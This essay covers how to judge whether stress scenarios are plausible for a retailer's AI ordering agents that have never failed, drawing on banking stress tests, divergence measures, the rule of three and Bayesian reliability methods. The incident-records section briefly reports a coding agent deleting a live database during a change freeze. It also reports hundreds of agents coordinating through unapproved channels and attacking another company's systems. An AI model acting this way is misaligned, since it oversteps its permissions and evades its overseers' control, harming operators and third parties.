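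Severity can also fall as shocks grow, for example if a manager takes over the ordering once demand passes some level. A tester who tries only the most extreme scenarios allowed would then miss the worst day, which comes from a less extreme scenario. Flood and Korenko (2015), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, treat such loss functions as needing an extension to their basic method. The basic method spreads a sparse grid of scenarios over a plausible joint distribution at whatever severity the tester chooses, which reduces the risk of blind spots.

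A distribution with several peaks causes another kind of disagreement. Suppose one day in twenty is a sale day, and sale days form a second peak centred at (4, −1), with uncorrelated shocks of the same spread as before. If severity is still *x* + *y*, the most plausible day that reaches 6 is now (5.5, 0.5), with a density 1.2 times that of A. A tester who requires a density at least as high as A's gets a slightly different sale day, with a severity of 6.1. The penalty of 0.533, applied to the logarithm of the density, gives a sale day with a severity of 6.8. None of the approaches returns A, though it is nearly as plausible as (5.5, 0.5) and needs a different repair. A search that starts from the average day and moves in small steps could stop at A and miss the sale days.

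The remedy is to look for every likely route to the failure. In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Deo (2026) calls a scenario plausible if it lies near one of the most likely configurations that produce a large loss, of which there may be several. Deo proves that as the loss threshold rises, the conditions that produce losses above it concentrate around these configurations.

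Deo also generates scenarios beyond the recorded range by stretching real records. The largest shock in each record grows by a chosen factor, and smaller shocks grow by less. With a factor of 2, a record of (3, 1) becomes (6, 1.41), so a day dominated by demand stays that way. On two simulated financial networks, this reproduced the distribution of large losses, even where rival generators produced no large losses. The method assumes losses grow in a regular way as shocks grow. A fault that starts only beyond the recorded range would break that assumption.

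### Comparing a scenario with a likelier one that does the same damage

A severity target can also serve as a check on a scenario that somebody has already found. Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021), in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, developed such a check for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and cover the losses when a trader defaults. International rules require clearing houses to size their emergency funds using "extreme but plausible" scenarios. The score is

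φ = density of the scenario / density of the most plausible scenario with at least the same loss

φ lies between 0 and 1. If an adversarial search returned (4, 2) to the retailer, its severity would be 6, the same as A's, but its density is 0.08 times A's. So φ is 0.08, and the retailer should study A instead.

Cohort and colleagues tried the score on 264 portfolios, each of which held one bond and bet against another. Their original six scenarios averaged 0.42, and adding four more raised the average to 0.53. In one portfolio, a new scenario caused about 2.2 times the loss of the old worst case and was about 19 times as likely, because none of the original scenarios covered the dangerous direction. In another portfolio, the new worst case was more severe but less likely, and the score was not enough to decide whether to keep it.

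A scenario can score high and still be unrealistic. If severity is *x* − *y*, scenario B is the most plausible day with a severity of 6, so it scores 1, the maximum, however rare such days are. That score means no more plausible scenario produces the same loss, but the loss itself may still be unrealistic. Cohort and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only to reject scenarios.

### Stress tests over whole distributions

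So far, each scenario has been a single day. A tester can instead ask what would happen if days in general changed, for example if surges became more common or messages slowed down. The scenario is then a distribution over days, and the tester needs a measure of how far it is from the reference distribution.

The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

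Here Q is the reference distribution and P the altered one. For each outcome, the logarithm measures how much more probable it is under P than under Q, and the sum averages this over outcomes drawn from P. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same. If Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 per toss. Ten tosses of the biased coin would typically be about 40 times as probable under P as under Q. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the divergence stays the same if the tester replaces delays with their logarithms.

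Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, search for the highest expected loss among all distributions within a chosen divergence of the reference distribution. Under regularity conditions, the worst distribution comes from multiplying the probability of each outcome by e^(θ × loss) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes severe outcomes more likely and mild ones less likely, and a larger divergence limit allows a larger θ.

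When the distribution is a bell curve and severity is *x* + *y*, the reweighting shifts the curve without changing its shape. A limit of 5.625, half of A's squared distance, moves the centre from (0, 0) to (3, 3) and raises the average severity from 0 to 6. The value of θ is then 1.875, and 1/θ is 0.533, the same penalty weight as before.

The results differ more when the failure is yes-or-no. If the threshold is *x* + *y* = 6, the retailer's agents fail about 1 day in 2,500. They fail on 3% of days under a distribution within a divergence of only 0.1 from the reference, which is equivalent to shifting a single shock by 0.45 standard deviations. The failing days keep their relative proportions in this distribution, so the tester sees the whole class of failures, not just the most likely one. A modest error in the reference distribution could therefore make a rare failure 75 times as common.

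Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, also worked out when the method stops working. If severity has a maximum, a large enough limit on divergence lets the worst distribution contain only the worst outcomes, and raising the limit further has no effect. For the yes-or-no failure, this happens at a divergence of about 7.8.

Fat tails are more troublesome. If the retailer's days follow the t-distribution and severity is *x* + *y*, the worst expected severity is infinite for every divergence limit above zero. Under such a distribution, moving a tiny share of days to very extreme conditions adds very little divergence, yet those days dominate the average. Real damage is finite because warehouses fill up, but the worst expected severity then depends heavily on warehouse capacity.

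Another drawback is that no distribution within a finite limit can give any probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference. If the retailer's model gives zero probability to two agents swapping identities, no reweighting will produce that failure. Breuer and Csiszár also leave the user to choose the size of the limit "by hand".

### The European Central Bank's divergence metric

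European regulators now use a version of this divergence to describe their own scenarios. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) explains how the European Central Bank assesses the recessions that banks face in EU-wide stress tests. The ECB uses a statistical model that predicts eight quantities, such as GDP, unemployment and house prices, from their recent values. A shock is the part of a quantity's value that the model fails to predict, so 12 quarters give 96 shocks per country. The ECB then calculates how far the distribution of these shocks must move to turn the official forecast into the adverse scenario.

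The Kullback-Leibler divergence, z, measures that movement, but its raw value means little to most readers. The metric therefore converts it into the bias of a coin:

q = ½ [1 + √(1 − e^(−2z/n))]

where n is the number of shocks. A value of 0.5 means a fair coin and no movement at all, and a value near 1 means a coin that almost always lands on the same side. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2023 one about 0.93 and the 2025 one close to 0.90.

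We can convert a score of 0.90 into standard deviations if we assume that the scenario shifts the averages of the shocks and leaves their spread unchanged. Then z is half the sum of the squared shifts. Putting q = 0.9 into the formula gives 2z/n = 1.02, so a typical shock moves by about 1.01 standard deviations. This is a moderately bad surprise in every quantity in every quarter for three years. The same calculation gives 0.70 for the 2020 scenario and 1.16 for the 2023 one. If only one shock moved, it would have to move by 9.9 standard deviations to produce a score of 0.90, which agrees with the 10 that Figueres and colleagues quote.

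Figueres and colleagues treat a score of 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a scenario that is "severe, but plausible". They support it with earlier research that described a score of 0.83 as "unlikely but not completely implausible". That research was describing a scenario in which the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates to 1% and holds them there for two years, not a banking crisis. The bound also doesn't correspond to a reasonable probability. If the shocks followed a bell curve, a movement in the scenario's direction as large as a score of 0.8 implies would happen by chance about once in 30 billion three-year periods. The model allows for fatter tails, which would make it less rare, but the 0.8 bound still reflects judgements that economists had already made.

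The metric also divides the divergence by the number of shocks, so that longer scenarios with more variables don't automatically score near 1. This division makes scores hard to carry over to other systems. Scenario A has a divergence of 5.625 over two shocks and scores 0.999. If the retailer described the same day with 96 conditions and left the other 94 undisturbed, the score would fall to 0.67. A tester who borrowed the central bank's range would reject A as too extreme when it is described with two conditions and as too mild when it is described with 96.

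Figueres and colleagues add measures that account for the state of the economy, because the same shocks do more damage when debts are high. On those measures, the 2025 scenario is more severe than the 2023 one, the reverse of the ranking by divergence.

### Scores from 0 to 100

The European framework also scores severity directly against past recessions, using a method adapted from *Measuring the Severity of Stress-Test Scenarios* (Durdu, Edge and Schwindt, 2017), which was built for the Federal Reserve's tests. In the original, a 4.2% fall in GDP, as in the Great Recession of 2007–09, scores 100, and a 0.6% fall, the average for mild recessions, scores 0. Other falls are scored linearly from these two points, so a fall of more than 4.2% scores above 100. For unemployment, a rise of 1.9 percentage points scores 0 and a rise of 5.1 points scores 100, and the peak level gets a separate score.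 In the European version, the average mild episode scores 0 and the worst on record scores 100.

These scores make it easy to compare years. According to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by about 30% in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario. On the scales of Durdu and colleagues, the unemployment peak scores 103 and the fall in house prices scores about 100. In every scenario from 2013 to 2017, house prices fell less than they did in the Great Recession.

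Durdu and colleagues wanted the comparison partly to stop scenarios from becoming milder in good times, when banks tend to build up risks. But measuring plausibility on recent data favors milder scenarios after a long calm period, because any crisis then looks further from normal.

Durdu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not measure how long a bad period lasts or how much it damages banks. Averaging the scores also hides whether the conditions could occur together, which is the difference between A and B. The Federal Reserve (2025) checks this separately by comparing how the variables move together in its scenarios with how they moved together in 2007–09.

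### The same scale before 2007

All these thresholds depend on which crises are in the record. Durdu and colleagues published a table from which their scale can be rebuilt as it would have looked in 2006, with the worst recession before then set to 100 and the same mild recessions set to 0.

| Measure | Worst before 2007 (scores 100) | Great Recession | Its score on the 2006 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
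| Fall in GDP | 3.6% | 4.2% | 120 |
| Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | 4.1 | 5.1 | 145 |
| Peak unemployment | 10.7% | 9.9% | 79 |
| Rise in corporate bond spreads (percentage points) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 180 |

The corporate bond spread is how much more interest companies pay than the government. A tester in 2006 who capped scenarios at 100 would have allowed the peak in unemployment but ruled out the rest of what followed.

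House prices would have been a worse problem. Durdu and colleagues count two housing slumps before 2005, but average house prices rose during both, by 26.6% and 10.5%, and fell only relative to incomes. That record contained no 30% fall in prices, so a scale based on it would not have included one. The Federal Reserve can use that figure in 2026 because house prices have since fallen that far.

The earlier research behind the divergence metric shows the same dependence. It compared two recessions with the same falls in output and rises in unemployment. The one caused by a financial shock scored 0.86, and the one with other causes 0.68. Financial recessions were rare in the data, which started in 1966, so the model needed a larger movement to produce one.

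## What can be said about probability when no failure has been recorded

Economists could build severity scales from past recessions. The retailer has no past failures to build a scale from, because its agents have never filled its warehouses. It does have a record of days when nothing went wrong, and that record limits how common the failure can be.

### The rule of three

Suppose *n* independent trials produce no failure. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

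(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 trials without a failure is 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test of a language model finds no harmful replies, standard statistical methods cannot put the lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply above zero. A record without failures can therefore be used to estimate how often a failure could happen at most, but not to show that one is possible.

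If the retailer has 300 clean days, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100 days, or three to four failures a year. The earlier estimates for failures like A and B ranged from 1 day in 220 to 1 day in 100 billion, depending on the failure and the assumed distribution. The record does not rule out any of them, because even at 1 in 220, 300 days would pass without a failure about a quarter of the time. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 days, the retailer would need 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. It could simulate that many days quickly, but clean simulated days put an upper limit on the failure rate only under the simulator's reference distribution, as with RARETRAP's reference measures.

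Language models are easier to sample, but showing that a failure is very rare still takes many samples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers models that give an unsafe reply about once in a million attempts. Demonstrating a rate that low takes 3 million replies with no unsafe ones among them, while a typical test might collect ten per prompt.

### Correlated trials and changing systems

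The derivation multiplies the probabilities of *n* successes, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose the retailer gets its 1,000 trials by running 100 scenarios on each of ten copies of the same AI model. If the copies always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 trials count as only 100, and the limit is 3 in 100.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions. They measured how strongly the copies' errors were correlated and used a standard formula to work out how many independent forecasters *N* copies were worth:

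N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to hardly more, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ.

If the same correlation held for the retailer's tests, its 1,000 runs would give only as much information as about 137 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 3 to 22 in 1,000. This is a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not what can be inferred from a record with no failures. The correlation of 0.70 may also be too high for the retailer's tests, because it comes from questions about common misconceptions, which the copies had all learned from the same training data.

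Mixing models from different developers helps only to a limited extent. In Begin and colleagues' tests, ten forecasters from different model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

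*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome and every model faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who say 50% before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, even if they learned from different sources.

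If the retailer replaced the model behind its largest warehouse's agent 40 days ago, it has only 40 days without a failure on the current system, and the upper limit on the daily probability of failure is about 7 in 100. The 260 earlier days count only if the retailer has some reason to believe that the new system is no worse than the old one, which the rule of three doesn't account for.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

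In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses beliefs about the failure rate as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of rates, which takes far more knowledge than anyone has. When testing produces few or no failures, the made-up details of the prior can determine the answer.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others have since developed it, mostly for software in nuclear plants and vehicles.

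*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for a rate 100 times lower, and simulations and checks of the car's backup systems make it 90% confident that its cars meet this target. The paper calculates how many miles the cars must drive without a fatal accident before the company can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

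The worst prior consists of two points. It puts 90% of the probability exactly on the company's goal, because a car that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good cars to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. After 69 million clean miles:

| Fatal accidents per 100 million miles | Prior probability | Chance of a clean record | Product |
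|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0109 (the goal) | 0.90 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 1.09 (the human rate) | 0.10 | 0.471 | 0.047 |

The probability that the car meets the goal is now 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) = 0.95, so 69 million miles are enough. Under the rule of three, the company would need 275 million. But if it had started with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal, it would need 476 million.

The final confidence therefore depends heavily on the initial 90%, which the driving raises by only five percentage points. The method's main advantage is that it makes this visible. With it, no amount of failure-free driving can show that the car is safer than the goal, because the worst prior gives no probability to a safer car.

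The retailer has much less to base a prior on. Suppose it is 50% confident that its agents fail at most once in 10,000 days, and wants to claim that they fail less than once in 1,000 days. Its 300 days without a failure raise its confidence in that claim from 50% to 57%.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to allow for doubt that the tests are independent. They found that, past a certain point, more failure-free tests can make the assessor less confident.

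In one example, a safety system acts only when needed. The assessor is 75% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000, but allows a 10% chance that the tests are correlated. The worst case is a system that falls short of the claim but whose tests all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they are unusually easy or because the checking program misses failures. Confidence in the claim rises from 75% to about 84% after 30,000 clean tests, then falls to 27% after 300,000. It falls because a longer test makes a clean record less likely for a good system that fails once in 100,000 uses, but barely changes the chance for the worst-case system.

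Part of this fall comes from the pessimism of the method, which treats every good system as if it only just met the goal. If the assessor is instead 75% confident that the software has no faults, confidence never falls. Salako and Zhao point out that this belief is reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant but not for a driving system based on machine learning. It is not reasonable for a language model either.

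A few isolated failures can justify more confidence than no failures, because they show that the tests can detect failure and that one failure doesn't cause the next. The retailer can get some of that benefit by feeding its monitoring system a few known disastrous days and checking that each one raises an alarm.

More recent work extends the method in ways that suit the retailer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out the lowest probability that software will run without failure for a given future period, such as the Christmas season. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying over evidence from before a change if the assessor can justify some confidence that the change was an improvement. The retailer could then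 count some of its 260 earlier days.

### Alternatives that the data could not reject

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a different approach, which requires no beliefs about failure rates. Their paper *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001) studies decision-makers who know their models are only approximations. Such a person can start from the reference distribution and also prepare for every alternative that the available data could not reliably reject.

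The *detection-error probability* measures how reliably data can distinguish a reference distribution from an alternative. It applies to a statistician who picks whichever distribution makes the data more probable, and it is the average of the probability of picking the alternative when the reference is true and the probability of picking the reference when the alternative is true. It is 0.5 if the data don't help distinguish the distributions and close to 0 if the distributions are easy to tell apart. It depends on the number of observations but not on their values, so a tester can calculate it before collecting any data.

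Suppose the reference is a bell curve and the alternative is the same curve with its average shifted by δ standard deviations. The average of *n* independent observations varies by 1/√n standard deviations, and the statistician goes wrong when it lands more than halfway towards the other curve. The error probability is therefore

e = Φ(−δ√n / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Since 10% of the curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, a 10% error rate means that δ√n / 2 = 1.28, or δ = 2.56 / √n. With 100 observations, the tester has to allow shifts of up to 0.26 standard deviations. With 4 observations, the figure is 1.28. The result is equivalent to a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence that tightens as data accumulate. For other models with normal errors, Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality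 Assumptions*, gives an exact method.

For the retailer, the method gives very different answers for common and rare conditions. With 300 days of data, the allowed shift is 0.15 standard deviations. A shift of that size toward scenario A raises the failure rate from 1 day in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,500. If the agents have worked through only four sale days, and the retailer uses the same bell curve as its reference for those days, the allowed shift is 1.28 standard deviations, and the failure could happen on 1 sale day in 50.

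The choice of error rate is a convention. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) accepts alternatives with a detection-error probability of at least 20%, and the model it fits to 74 observations has a probability of 31%. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% cuts the allowed shift for 100 observations from 0.26 to 0.17.

A shift in the average is also one of the easier errors to detect. Suppose instead that the alternative adds a new kind of failure that happens on a share *p* of days, and the reference gives it zero probability. The statistician can be wrong only if the alternative is true and the record is clean, so an average error rate of 10% across the two cases allows a 20% chance of a clean record under the alternative. Over 300 days, the new failure could then happen as often as 1 day in 190. An average error rate of 2.5% gives the rule of three.

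Some model errors can't be detected even from infinitely long records, a case Hansen and Sargent considered. The retailer could make such an error about what its agents would do in conditions that never arise in its logs.

### What rests on one unknown correlation

Scenario B shows how much a single unmeasured number can matter, here the correlation ρ between demand and message delay. At (3, −3), the Mahalanobis distance simplifies to √(18 / (1 − ρ)). B is a case of the failure in which *x* − *y* reaches 6, and the table also shows how often this happens under the bell curve.

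| Correlation | Distance of B | How often x − y reaches 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.71 | 1 day in 100 billion |
| 0 | 4.24 | 1 day in 90,000 |
| −0.6 | 3.35 | 1 day in 2,500 |

The retailer can estimate the correlation well on ordinary days. If 300 days give an estimate of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.67, and B is more than 6 standard deviations away throughout that range. If the same estimate came from only ten days of heavy demand, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.89, and B could be between 4.1 and 12.9 standard deviations away. The ten days are more relevant than the 300 because B requires heavy demand.

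It is often easier to ask which correlation would change the decision. If the retailer would repair any failure that happens more than once in 10,000 days, it would repair B when the correlation is below about −0.3. The network engineer then has to judge whether messages could get clearly faster as demand rises, and an engineer who knows about the rented servers can do that without statistics.

The correlation between the agents' errors matters just as much. Suppose each of two agents orders far too much on 1 day in 100. If their errors are independent, both do so on 1 day in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.7, as it was between Begin and colleagues' copies, both do so on 1 day in 142. Training can also change the correlation. In one model family they tested, training on human preferences, a common step in making a chatbot, raised it from 0.56 to 0.80. An update that improves each agent could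 therefore change the retailer's joint failure rate.

### Borrowing the record of trading algorithms

A tester without a failure record can look for a similar system that has one. Writers on AI risk often choose automated trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, leading US share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI.

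The crash is good evidence that participants that "behaved correctly given their inputs" (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026) can amplify a shock that none of them caused alone. Scenario B works the same way, since each of the retailer's agents responds sensibly to the orders it sees. The fact that no single agent does anything wrong is therefore not a good reason to reject B.

Using the crash to estimate how often B would happen is much harder to justify, because the rate depends on details that differ. A fall in price reaches every trader at once, whereas the retailer's agents message one another, so a spiral may stay among three warehouses. Trading also has order limits and kill switches outside the algorithms, which the retailer may lack. And if the retailer's agents all run on one model, they may react more alike than competing firms' algorithms do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial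 Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a shared model as a common factor behind trading agents' actions, and argues that adding more agents on the same model does not reduce the risk.

There are two further objections to the transfer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that the 2010 algorithms were not AI agents, which could probably exploit an unstable market more flexibly or even destabilise it deliberately. The cause of the crash is also disputed. Investigators blamed one very large sell order and the algorithmic selling that followed, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports later studies finding that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. If the crash needed an unusual order from outside, its frequency depends on how often such orders arrive, and the retailer's warehouses have no equivalent of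 these orders.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a disciplined way to use an old system's record as evidence about a new one. The assessor has to state a probability that the new system is no more prone to failure than the old one, and the calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that probability. An assessor who accepts that AI agents are more flexible than trading algorithms will find it hard to justify a high value for that probability.

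### Incident records of AI agents

Incident records for AI agents are growing quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases, but it studied breakdowns between agents and people. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reports that 82% of documented agent failures in production involved more than one of four levels: the single agent, a group of interacting agents, the people supervising them and the whole automated fleet.

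The 82% is a share of known failures and does not measure how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) explains why even such a share is hard to interpret. Its catalogue contains 487 records disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Of the 336 in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, but removing the ten largest sources raises the figure to 40%. Much of the catalogue consists of security researchers' reports of weaknesses, which rarely involve harm, so the share involving harm depends on who publishes. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and Kumar and colleagues say the catalogue cannot support failure rates.

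The catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in tests. In 92 of its records, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of these failures did real harm. In one case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Kumar and colleagues compared the catalogue with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on AI agents, and found that every test case in the benchmark involved an attacker. A retailer that relied on such a benchmark would never test for scenarios A and B.

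*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes two incidents in 2026 in which large groups of OpenAI's agents, working on unrelated tasks with no approved way to communicate, found a way to coordinate. In one of them, about 700 agents attacked another company's systems. The incidents show that such coordination is possible. But they share a development context, so counting them as two independent failures would be a mistake, like counting ten copies of a model as ten trials. The investigators also warned that their automated analysis might overstate how coordinated the agents were.

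Estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the uneventful runs, and companies that supply agents are best placed to provide it. If a supplier could show that 400 similar customers had each run its agents for 200 days without overfilling a warehouse, the rule of three would turn those 80,000 days into an upper limit of about 1 failure in 27,000 days. The limit would be much weaker if all the customers ran the same model, because a bad update that nobody has installed yet could make all 400 fail in the same week.

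## Choosing a plausibility threshold for systems with no failure history

The retailer must decide whether to pay for a repair, even though its evidence is consistent with a wide range of probabilities for a failure it has never seen. A *plausibility threshold* is the level below which a tester sets a scenario aside. Testers can use several rules to set that level without a record of crises, and these rules give different answers for the same scenario.

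### One cutoff for every scenario

The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff. In banking, the European Central Bank judges every adverse scenario against the same range of scores. Nuclear regulators use probabilities instead. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, for example, expects plants to withstand natural hazards that occur about once in 10,000 years. A fixed cutoff is easy to audit, and it stops a manager from raising the threshold to exclude an inconvenient scenario.

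A numerical cutoff requires a fairly precise probability estimate. If the evidence shows only that the annual chance of a failure is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range and cannot show whether the failure is plausible.

Whether a failure passes a fixed cutoff also depends on how finely the tester describes it. Suppose a spiral of orders happens once in 1,000 years, and a search returns it as 20 equally likely variants that differ in which warehouse starts the spiral. Each variant happens once in 20,000 years, so if the cutoff lies between those two rates, a tester who checks the variants one at a time rejects all 20, even though the spiral itself passes. The cutoff has to apply to the whole class of failures.

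### Reasonable worst cases

The UK government plans for emergencies using a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each risk. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the risks. Each risk then gets an impact score from 1 to 5 and a likelihood band for the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for attacks.

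The lowest band covers anything below 0.2% over five years, or roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, so annual risks of 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 3 million both fall in it. The range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year covers three of the five bands.

Earlier guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, asked for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. According to the Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), only two disease scenarios met the required threshold of likelihood before 2020: pandemic influenza, with up to 820,000 deaths, and a new disease on the scale of the 2002–03 SARS outbreak, with about 200 deaths in most editions. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

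An expert committee had called an outbreak like SARS "likely", but added that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department then based its scenario on SARS alone, so its plan left out larger outbreaks because evidence about them was lacking. The Inquiry called this omission a fundamental error and recommended a wider range of scenarios for each risk. It also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that priorities should not be based mainly on likelihood, because likelihood is hard to assess with confidence.

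The officials kept the list short for lack of capacity. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that her team could not realistically plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. A planner who gives less weight to likelihood needs another way to keep the list short enough to plan for.

### "Severe but plausible" disruption

UK financial regulators use the phrase "severe but plausible" instead of a numerical band. Under operational-resilience rules that took effect in 2022, banks and insurers identify their important services, such as payments, and set the maximum tolerable disruption for each. They must then show they can stay within that limit during severe but plausible disruption. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the regulators use the same phrase for CBEST, a programme in which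 testers imitate real attackers on a firm's live systems.

These rules specify the harm and leave firms to judge which scenarios are plausible. They give no probability, so two banks can apply "plausible" to very different events. The Federal Reserve's Covid-19 scenarios showed how broadly the word can be interpreted.

### Stress tests for AI in 2026

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee noted that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no cyber or market stress tests specific to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee urged them to start running such tests to prepare firms for shocks that automated systems trigger (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026).

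In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was analysing scenarios to cover "a wide range of plausible outcomes" from AI investment and adoption. It was also working with counterparts abroad on simulations to find the conditions under which AI trading agents might herd, meaning that they act alike and make a market shock worse. A taskforce of firms and authorities had published two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use AI.

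By early December, the Bank of England had announced a stress test with a frontier AI scenario but had not run it. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes the 2026 edition as a test of disruption at cloud and other outside suppliers. The 2027 edition will include the AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and the authorities also scheduled a December exercise on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

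A separate test of private markets assumes a "severe but plausible" global shock, in which AI valuations fall and AI development slows. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next test of this kind, though the Bank had not decided.

None of these announcements defines "plausible" numerically. The herding simulations won't provide a number by themselves, because they show the conditions under which agents act alike, and somebody still has to judge how often those conditions arise. The question is becoming more pressing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) refers to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

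### A threshold that depends on harm and cost

A repair is worth its price if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. If a failure costs L and a repair costs C a year and prevents a share *e* of the failures, the threshold is

p* = C / (e × L)

The threshold falls as the harm grows and as the repair gets cheaper. Suppose a spiral of orders would cost the retailer £20 million, and the annual probability lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between £200 and £200,000 a year. The retailer considers three repairs, each of which would prevent the failure completely:

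| Repair | Cost per year | Threshold | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit on unusually large orders | £150 | 1 in 133,000 | Yes, anywhere in the range |
| A part-time reviewer for large orders | £20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the probability |
| Staff in place of the agents | £300,000 | 1 in 67 | No, anywhere in the range |

The range spans a factor of a thousand, but it is enough to make two of the three decisions. The retailer can install the limit today without further research into how often the failure would happen.

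Whether to hire the reviewer is harder to decide, because the middle of the range depends on how the retailer measures it. The midpoint of the exponents gives a probability of about 1 in 3,200, so the expected loss is £6,300 and the reviewer isn't worth hiring. But if the true probability is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range, the average probability is about 1 in 690 and the expected loss is £29,000. The reviewer is then worth hiring on average, even though there is a two-thirds chance that the true probability is below the threshold.

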